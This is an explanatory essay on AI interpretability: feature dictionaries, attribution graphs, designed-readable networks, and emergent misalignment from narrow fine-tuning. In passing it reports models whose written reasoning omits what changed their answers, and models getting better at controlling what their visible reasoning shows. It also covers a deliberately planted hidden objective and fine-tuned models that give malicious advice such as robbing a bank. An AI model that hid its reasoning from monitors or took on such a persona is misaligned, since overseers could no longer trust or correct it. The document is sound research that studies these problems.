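In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether sparse autoencoders find the same features each time they are trained. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features matched. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this instability among the method's failures, along with duplicate features and features that are never active.

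The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a study by Patrick Leask and colleagues to argue that features are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity. In one of the study's examples, a feature for Einstein could be split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. It is unclear which description is right, and perhaps neither is. A dictionary can still be useful, but its entries are unlikely to be the basic units of a model's activity.

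### Tracing one answer through the network

A list of active features does not explain how the model got from the question to its answer. Attribution graphs are meant to fill this gap. Each is a diagram for a single prompt, in which arrows show how strongly each feature contributed to later ones. Researchers at Anthropic make them in roughly four steps:

1. They train a replacement for part of the model, which imitates what the neurons compute but uses sparse features.
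2. They run the prompt and add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original. They also hold the attention pattern fixed.
3. They calculate each feature's direct effect on every later feature. If a feature has strength 3 and a connection of 0.5 to another, it contributes 1.5.
4. They delete weak connections, group similar features and test the result by changing features in the original model.

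Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" leads to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. To study Haiku, they used a replacement model with 30 million features. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, where one estimates the sum and the other computes its last digit, 5.

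Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs show only part of the mechanism. In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time without corrections. The corrections make the two models agree on a given prompt, but nobody knows what the corrections represent. The graph also treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

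*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that one standard automatic method for finding circuits returns markedly different results when researchers only paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. An explanation of how a model answers one wording of a question may therefore not apply to another wording.

### Reading what the model writes

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than a graph of features, and it shows how the model presents its route to the answer. It is also part of the computation, because the model takes the text as input as it continues and can use it to store intermediate results. For a long calculation, the model may have to write down some of the steps.

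A model's written reasoning can still leave out what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

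The test is somewhat artificial, and a model that could not do a task without writing out the steps would be less able to omit them. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this safeguard is weakening. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also says that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

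Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards is even less reliable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from human-written text, separately from learning how to add.

### Trying the methods where the answer is known

Nobody can check an explanation of a language model against the correct one, so it makes sense to try the same methods on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the chip from an early Atari games console. Their simulation tracked every wire and all 3,510 transistors, far more detail than any neuroscientist has about a brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

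They disabled each transistor in turn and noted which games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 affected one or two games. The chip's transistors form general-purpose components, such as those that add numbers, and none is specific to one game. Disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong if that game depends on a component the other two don't need, and someone could easily mistake it for a Donkey Kong transistor.

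Observing the chip also gave misleading results. The activity of some transistors was related to the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn, though their function was not to represent brightness. Other analyses found real signals, including the chip's clock, but none of the researchers' methods recovered the description an engineer would give, in terms of registers, an arithmetic unit and an instruction decoder.

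The ablations correctly identified transistors that each game needed, but it would be a mistake to infer a part's function from the damage its removal causes. Nanda and colleagues avoided this mistake by first proposing a complete algorithm and then testing its predictions. The chip example is a reason not to collect the effects of ablations and hope that an explanation will emerge, but it doesn't show that ablation is useless to people with a good hypothesis.

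Researchers have also built networks around a known algorithm. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that translates short programs, such as those for sorting or counting words, directly into the weights of a transformer. An automatic ablation method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues recovered the intended circuits in two small Tracr networks. These networks are unusually clean, though, so success on them may not carry over to trained ones. Rohan Gupta and colleagues later trained more realistic networks to follow a given algorithm, to provide a harder test for such methods.

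Amodei describes a larger trial, closer to what people want from interpretability, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. According to *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams succeeded, and some of them used sparse features. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. The successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, so the experiment does not show how much the features contributed.

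### Several explanations for one network

Several explanations of the same network may all score perfectly on the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can build this from simpler operations in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking whether only the first is true or only the second.

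The researchers began with ablation, removing every possible combination of neurons and connections, and kept the 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on all the test data. Judged by accuracy alone, each of these circuits fully explained the network's behaviour. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such that the operations fitted together and matched the neurons' activity. Circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

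Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could be carrying out their steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and required both to give the same result every time. Both algorithms passed, and they could be located in the network in 159 ways. This is stronger evidence than the count of circuits because the rest of the network stays in place during the test. Many of the 85 circuits might be spare capacity that the intact network does not rely on.

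Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

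Méloux and colleagues' requirement for an interpretation is close to the closure condition for a macro-level description. Running the network and then interpreting the result must give the same answer as interpreting first and then running the algorithm. So a description can have zero closure error on all the tested inputs and still have thousands of competing descriptions. This is less surprising for a task with only four possible inputs, apart from noise, than for a language model. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

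Preferring the simplest explanation does not narrow the candidates to one, because many are about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and few of them are troubled by this. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise accept several explanations, as long as they agree on the cases she cares about. But if she wants to know whether a model considered deceiving her, two explanations that disagree about this are not equally good, and she needs a further test to decide between them.

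### Starting from the parts or from the whole

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025) that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. Neural networks are complex systems, with a huge number of parts and many weak interactions between them. Meteorologists do not trace individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. They think researchers should study AI from the top down as well.

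They also argue from length, much as Lillicrap and Kording do. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph at a time. A shorter description has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also review problems the field has had. Pictures of what excites a neuron tend to be abstract, and many neurons respond to unrelated things. Some maps meant to show which image regions mattered to a network barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in its layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers looked at a different set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-weight model used for one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders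 lower priority after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty. Typically, researchers record a model's activity on honest and dishonest statements and use the difference to find a direction. They can then measure the model's activity along that direction or push it either way, without knowing how the model computes the pattern. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and infer that studying single components reveals little. This finding is also a reason for caution about ablation, the practice of removing a part to see what it does, because a part can matter in the intact model even if others take over when it is gone.

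Amodei had argued the opposite a month earlier. He expected interpretability to become something like a reliable brain scan for AI within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. His main evidence was the recent work on features and circuits and the experiment in which teams looked for a planted flaw. He admitted that his colleagues had traced only a few circuits by hand, out of the millions he expected to exist. These results justify continuing the research, but they hardly justify predicting a date. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that a brain scan shows which regions are active and does not follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so his comparison suits their approach better.

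Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, had already answered several of these objections. They recommend using the strategies of the life sciences instead of inspecting billions of weights one by one. Researchers divide a behaviour into simpler functions, look for the parts responsible for each, and then try to put the system back together. The parts can be neurons or patterns spread over many neurons, and Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability. On that definition, much of the dispute is about which level to start from.

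The best example from Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They grouped the neurons of the network's first five layers into families and followed the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. They tested the detectors on artificial images to check that they responded to curves in general and not to particular curved objects. Cammarata's team then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the algorithm they thought they had found. The new network responded to images much as the original did. The circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe it, partly because the same pattern recurs for curves at different angles.

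This is a better test than ablation alone, since a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced a network that responded differently. It also weakens the argument about length, because the terabytes don't rule out a short account of one thing a model does, even if they rule out a short account of everything it does. The explanation of cellular automata by particles also began with small parts and arrived at a short, higher-level description.

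Critics say that biologists do not understand the brain either. Kästner and Crook reply that AI researchers know the architecture, the training data and every weight, and can run any experiment they like. The microprocessor study shows that such access isn't enough, because Jonas and Kording had it too. Researchers also need to think of the right hypotheses. Kästner and Crook accept that researchers may lack the right concepts at first, but expect them to invent new ones, as scientists in other fields have. They think that networks divide into parts to different degrees, and that only research can settle how far a given network does. They hope that findings about one model will apply to others, which would reduce the work needed, and they would reserve that work for uses where mistakes are serious.

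They also describe a case in which examining a network's internals helped explain the kind of odd failure that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about. The image model CLIP identified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary tests had not predicted this, and highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not have explained why it outweighed the fruit in the model's answer. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded to both pictures of a thing and its written name. Anyone who knew about those neurons could predict that other labels would cause similar errors.

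## Designing systems so that people can understand them

We can describe InceptionV1's curve detectors in a few sentences because training happened to give the network a regular structure. Engineers can try to design a system so that an explanation is available from the start, rather than rely on luck.

### Flint's argument

Flint (2020), in *Search versus design*, argues that human designers normally work this way and that search does not:

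1. People can trust a simple system on the basis of tests, but to trust a complicated one they have to understand how it works.
2. They understand a complicated system by dividing it into parts, each with an account that is both simple and accurate.
3. Human designers produce these accounts as they build. They alternate between construction, which is putting things together until something works, and factorisation, which is rearranging the result into parts that a short description can cover.
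4. Search constructs and evaluates, but never factorises.
5. Therefore the products of search lack such accounts, and people cannot trust the complicated ones.

Suppose an engineer needs a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, and a single mistake would kill people. She could train a neural network under ideal conditions, since she knows exactly what a correct answer is and can generate unlimited examples. Flint would not rely on the network even if it passed every test. Any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and looking at a mass of weights would not assure the engineer that the network works beyond them. She would have to take the network apart and write down what each piece does.

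A handwritten program could instead take the numbers one at a time and insert each in its place among those already sorted. Each insertion keeps the sorted part in order, so the method works for lists of any length. The programmer needed to know this to write the program, and anyone who reads the program can check this reasoning too.

The first premise is too strong for sorting, where a machine-checked proof could establish trust instead, but it is more plausible for a task like recognising cats. Flint's evidence for the third premise is mostly common experience, plus about five hours of programming with notes every ten minutes. During that time, a server returned an error code that usually means "access forbidden", and Flint spent some time fixing the login before finding that the requested project did not exist yet. So designers' accounts can be wrong too, though a few experiments easily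 corrected this one.

Flint gives two reasons for the fourth premise. The first is that trial and error works equally well whether or not anyone can follow the result. The second is that the vast majority of possible programs and networks are hard to follow. The second reason is weak by itself, because training does not pick networks at random, so the reason's strength depends on which networks training tends to reach.

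### When search produces separable parts

Living things are products of search, and they have separable parts such as organs and cells. Flint accepts this and suggests that evolution somewhat favours such parts because a genome can hold only a limited amount of information. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon proposed another reason, using a story about two watchmakers.

Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units. An interruption costs him only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is p for each part added, and q = 1 − p, the average number of steps needed to add n parts without an interruption is

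(1 − qⁿ) / (p qⁿ).

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora assembles 111 units at about 10.6 steps each, or roughly 1,170 in total, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.) Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if they can pass through stable intermediate forms, so most complex systems we find in nature should be hierarchies.

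Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature, while the rooms can still differ for days. Predicting the building's temperatures over the next few days therefore requires only one temperature per room. In this way, a nearly decomposable system has a good coarse-graining.

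The watchmaker argument does not apply to training a neural network, because the weights keep their values when training pauses. But in two experiments with simulated evolution, other conditions favoured separable parts.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) evolved small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect when the first two inputs differed *and* the last two differed. The other goal replaced *and* with *or*. When the goal stayed fixed, the evolved circuits worked but were tangled. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits evolved a separate part for each pair of inputs and another that combined the results. These circuits adapted to each switch within a few generations, because the two goals share their subproblems and a circuit with separate parts needs only a small change. When the goal stopped switching, the separation decayed.

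Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalised connections. Their networks took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether the left half and the right half both contained a certain kind of pattern. The researchers measured modularity by how much more the connections cluster within groups of neurons than chance would predict. Networks selected for performance alone typically scored 0.18, while those selected for performance and a low connection penalty typically scored 0.42. In more than half of the runs with the penalty, the network handled the left and right halves in separate modules, which didn't happen in any of the runs without it.

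Flint's fourth premise is therefore false as a general statement about search but reasonable as a default. Search can produce separable parts if the conditions reward them, and an engineer can choose the conditions. But separable parts aren't necessarily understandable. Biologists can isolate a gene without knowing what it does. Flint proposes automating design itself, so that computers produce systems together with accurate accounts of them. Most researchers have tried the more modest approach of constraining the search.

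### Simple models and named concepts

The oldest constraint is to allow only models that a person can read. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models used for high-stakes decisions and to use readable models instead. One of the examples Flint repeats is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. A defendant can check and dispute the rules, which predict an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three. Otherwise they predict no arrest.

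Rudin thinks that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy. Many models fit any finite set of data almost equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, so there is a fair chance that one of them is simple. A 2021 blog post, *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse...*, describes a practical test, which is to fit several very different models to the same data. If they all do about equally well, a simple one may do so too. A commenter there who estimated the fire risk of electricity poles started with elaborate machine-learning models, then tried a simple logistic regression and found it equally accurate.

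These examples use tables in which each column already means something, whereas a single pixel or letter means very little. Nobody has found a short list of rules for recognising cats or writing an essay. Flint adds that people can understand a complicated thing if it comes with a good manual. People can't understand a 3D printer at a glance, as they can a hammer, but they can learn to use one.

Readable rules can also come from a self-organising process. *Teleodynamic Learning* (ter Horst and Zambrano, 2026) describes a system in which rules gain "energy" when they predict well, and lose it and die out when they fail. Adding a rule also uses energy, so the rule set stops growing by itself. On a classic dataset of 150 irises, the system classified 93.3% of test flowers correctly, compared with 91.1% for logistic regression. Both figures fit a test set of 45 flowers, in which case the difference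 is a single flower. The other two datasets were also small, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform on harder tasks.

A concept bottleneck applies the idea of readable rules to a neural network. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2020. The network first turns its input x into scores c for concepts that people have named, and then predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

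x → c → y.

A network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might first score bone spurs and joint narrowing, then add the scores using fixed weights. A doctor who sees that the network missed a spur can correct that score and get a new grade.

However, the names can be misleading. A network might give "bone spurs" a score of 0.91 for one hospital's X-rays and 0.93 for another's. A doctor would read both scores as "yes", but the second stage could learn to use the difference to identify the hospital. Researchers call this concept leakage. A fixed list of concepts also leaves things out. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that add a second channel for whatever the named concepts miss and train it not to duplicate them. The extra channel makes the network more capable, but people can no longer read everything that affects its answer.

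### Networks with few connections

OpenAI restricted its sparse networks' connections instead of their vocabulary, much as Clune and his colleagues did by penalising connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every layer to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until the sparsest models kept about one in 1,000.

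To measure whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activity. Circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts also severely damaged performance on the task.

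The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. When the quoted text has to end, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second neuron.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. After ten tokens, a nested list has an average of 0.2 and a plain list 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Flint wants this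 kind of knowledge before trusting a system, because people can use it to predict where the system will fail before they see it happen.

Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to use. At a given total size, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. But the researchers could not keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described doing so as a challenge.

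The three circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand were also favourable cases. The team chose them for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each. The main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while those of the bracket circuit have 283. The team thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task beforehand.

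Other researchers have since reached mixed conclusions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models. But in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated OpenAI's main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. This can happen because the method searches for any small set of parts that does the task while the rest is frozen, and such a set may work differently from the intact model. The successful prediction about long lists is some evidence that the bracket circuit does reflect the intact model's computations, since the intact model failed as predicted.

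### A language model built around concepts

*From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should build concepts into language models instead of trying to recover them afterwards. The company Guide Labs has done this on the largest scale so far with Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). It fills in blanked-out words in blocks of 64 tokens, unlike most language models, which write strictly from left to right.

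The team first used AI to make a list of over 33,000 concepts and to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. It then inserted a concept module just before the model's final step. The module splits the internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. For example, the word "goal" might get 3.0 from a football concept, 0.8 from a news concept, 0.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.2 from the remainder, for a total of 4.5. Up to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts can contribute at a time.

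On average, the concepts account for about 88% of the size of these contributions in the base model. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one, so it does not mean that people can understand 88% of a prediction. Leaving out the remainder in a smaller model raised the share to 100% by construction, but accuracy fell from 36% to 31% on a test where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance.

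The table compares Steerling's average test scores with those of other open models of similar size. The two columns use different sets of tests, and the right-hand column covers versions that developers trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
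| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling competitive because its base version comes within about 10% of the average of the comparison models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The instruction-following version is about 26% below the average of the models it is compared with. Neither gap shows how much the concept module lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data and computation. LLaDA is the most similar model, as it also fills in blanks, but it too used more computation than Steerling.

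In smaller, better controlled experiments, the team trained models with and without the module on the same data, over a thousandfold range of computing power. As computing power grew, error fell slightly faster in the models with the module than in those without it. But Madsen and colleagues warn that this is partly because the module handicaps the smallest models, where the concept list takes up most of the weights (about 89% in a model with 10 million weights, compared with 4% in Steerling). The experiments therefore support the claim that the module's added error need not grow with model size, but they don't show that larger models with the module will match ordinary ones.

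### Readable parts and surprising wholes

People can read every part of a system and still not understand the whole. The checkerboard rule's table and Reynolds's three rules for birds are easy to read, but neither shows how the whole system will behave.

One objection to both kinds of readable network is that people may still be unable to understand the whole model. Steerling's sums show exactly how active concepts produce a word, but not why those concepts became active, which depends on all the layers before the module. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim people can understand the entire model. In a sparse network, people can in principle follow every step, but there may be too many. When leogao (2025) announced the sparse models in a forum post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two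 neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues agree that explanations of complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that people might need AI to make sense of them.

Readability can change unexpectedly with scale. In the last third of Steerling's main training run, the labelled and unlabelled concepts began to carry overlapping information. The small trial runs had not shown this, so anyone who had certified the design on small models would have missed it. The developers attribute the overlap to two training schedules that became harsher at the same time. A change to the training method reduced the overlap by 19%, but later training the model to follow instructions raised it above its earlier level.

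Flint's full definition of a comprehensible system partly answers the objection. It requires comprehensible parts and only a limited amount of construction between them and the whole. The checkerboard automaton fails this test if its only levels of description are table entries and final answers. It comes much closer to passing with a level of regions and moving boundaries in between. So an engineer should aim for readable descriptions at every level, each only a short step above the last.

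We can use Simon's watch to estimate how much work this would take. If a person can follow ten parts at a time, a watch with 1,000 parts needs 111 accounts on three levels. A system with ten billion parts would need about 1.1 billion accounts, but only ten levels. Nobody could read them all, though someone with a specific question might need to follow only one path from top to bottom. Following a single path works only if the system is nearly decomposable. If every part strongly affects every other, there are no short paths, and giving the parts readable names will not help much.

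### Whether readability has to cost capability

Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and readability, Gao and colleagues measured a steep one, and Madsen and colleagues found only a slight one. These results are easier to reconcile when we consider how much each method makes readable. A list of rules is readable throughout, but works only for problems with short solutions. Steerling makes one late step readable, and keeps unlabelled concepts and a remainder for what the labels miss. The sparse models make the entire computation readable, and their trade-off is by far the steepest.

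Flint thinks the real trade-off is between readability and ease of implementation. On this view, readable models are hard to find only until somebody invents a good method that everyone can use. Some of the inefficiency of sparse models does look temporary. For example, many of their neurons stop working during training, and better software could probably make the models run faster. But Gao and colleagues think networks with scattered connections are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they don't expect to train a frontier model this way. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, or a sparse counterpart of a frontier model that covers only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

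Sutton's bitter lesson suggests that a fixed list of human concepts will eventually hold a model back. Steerling's developers have partly avoided this by letting the model learn most of its concepts itself. The model loses accuracy without the remainder, which suggests that they needed to give it some freedom. But the more freedom they give it, the more they have to explain afterwards, with the same difficulties as for an ordinary network.

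McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model and showed that many different networks can have almost the same score. This example of the Rashomon effect in large networks doesn't imply that any of them is readable, or that training could find a readable one with a reasonable amount of computing. A more direct test would be to train two models of Steerling's size on the same data with the same computing budget, one with the concept module and one without. Madsen and colleagues made this comparison only for smaller models.

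## Using knowledge of a network to steer what it learns

Sparse connections and named concepts make a network easier to interpret, but its training examples still determine most of what it learns. It may learn far more from them than anyone intended.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they then asked the model about other subjects, about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to what its developers wanted. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. The flawed code alone cannot explain it, because in a control experiment,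 training on insecure code did not cause misalignment if the user had asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same result in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with good and bad answers. Training GPT-4o on the bad answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training it on good answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous ones.

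Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and is rewarded for some of them, had a similar effect when the researchers rewarded bad answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the training activated something the model already contained.

Other models react in the same way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes a 2026 experiment in which training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. This figure is not comparable with Betley's 20% because the questions and grading differed.

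### What changed inside the models

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse dictionary of 2.1 million features. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then amplified each one in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment. Ten had the strongest influence. The top one, which they named "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the others related to sarcasm.

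These findings suggest an explanation. A model trained on a huge amount of text learns to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones. If engineers then train it to give bad advice, becoming more like a nasty character reduces its error, but such a character also does many other bad things. Engineers may think they are only teaching the model to write insecure code, but the change inside it is closer to becoming this sort of character.

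Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activity on each test question before the harmful training to partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Both results fit the idea that the training brings out something already present in the model.

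The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared in ordinary tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, when the tests still detected no misalignment. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

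The researchers already knew which misbehaviour to look for and which questions would provoke it, but an engineer may not. They therefore repeated the first step using only the training examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activity had risen most. Someone would still have had to recognise them as a problem, but a list of 100 is short enough to read through.

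### Patterning

Comparing features before and after training can explain what went wrong, but an engineer would like to know beforehand which data to use. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) propose a way to calculate which training data would produce a desired structure in a network. Patterning is an inverse problem, and they call it the dual of interpretability, where researchers start with a trained network and work out what structure its training produced.

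Their starting point is the equation

dμ = χ dh.

Here μ is a list of numbers that describe the network's internal structure. To get each number, Wang and Murfet randomly vary the weights of one component of a trained network, favouring settings that keep the error low, and average how much the error rises. This average reflects how tightly the task constrains that component. The symbol h stands for the make-up of the training data, such as how much extra weight each kind of example gets, and d means a small change. The table χ contains the susceptibilities. Its entry in row i and column k is the change in the i-th structural number per unit of extra weight on the k-th kind of example. Physicists use "susceptibility" for how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

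We can estimate the susceptibility χ without a new training run for every kind of example. Suppose the randomly varied settings that do well on an example also tend to have a high value of some structural quantity. Giving that example more weight would favour those settings, so the average of the quantity would rise. Up to a constant factor, χ is therefore minus the covariance between the quantity and the network's error on the example, measured relative to its average error.

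To go from a wanted structure to the data, Wang and Murfet invert the equation:

dh = χ† dμ.

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. It equals the ordinary inverse when χ has one. If several changes in the data would produce the desired result, the pseudoinverse gives the smallest, and if none would, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

A made-up network with two circuits and two kinds of training text is enough to show how this works. Its susceptibilities are:

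| | Repeated passages | Lists of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying circuit | 4 | 1 |
| Counting circuit | 2 | 3 |

The engineer wants to raise the copying circuit's number by 0.1 and leave the counting circuit's number alone. If h₁ and h₂ are the extra weights on the two kinds of text, she needs

4h₁ + h₂ = 0.1 and 2h₁ + 3h₂ = 0.

The solution is h₁ = 0.03 and h₂ = −0.02, so she should give repeated passages 3% more weight and lists of numbers 2% less. If she changed only the repeated passages, giving them 2.5% more weight, she would also reach her target for copying, but she would raise the counting circuit's number by 0.05.

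The calculation becomes unreliable when both circuits respond to the data in nearly the same way. If the bottom row were 4 and 1.1, the solution would be to give repeated passages 27.5% more weight and remove the lists altogether. But the equation holds only for small changes, so the engineer would have little reason to trust this answer.

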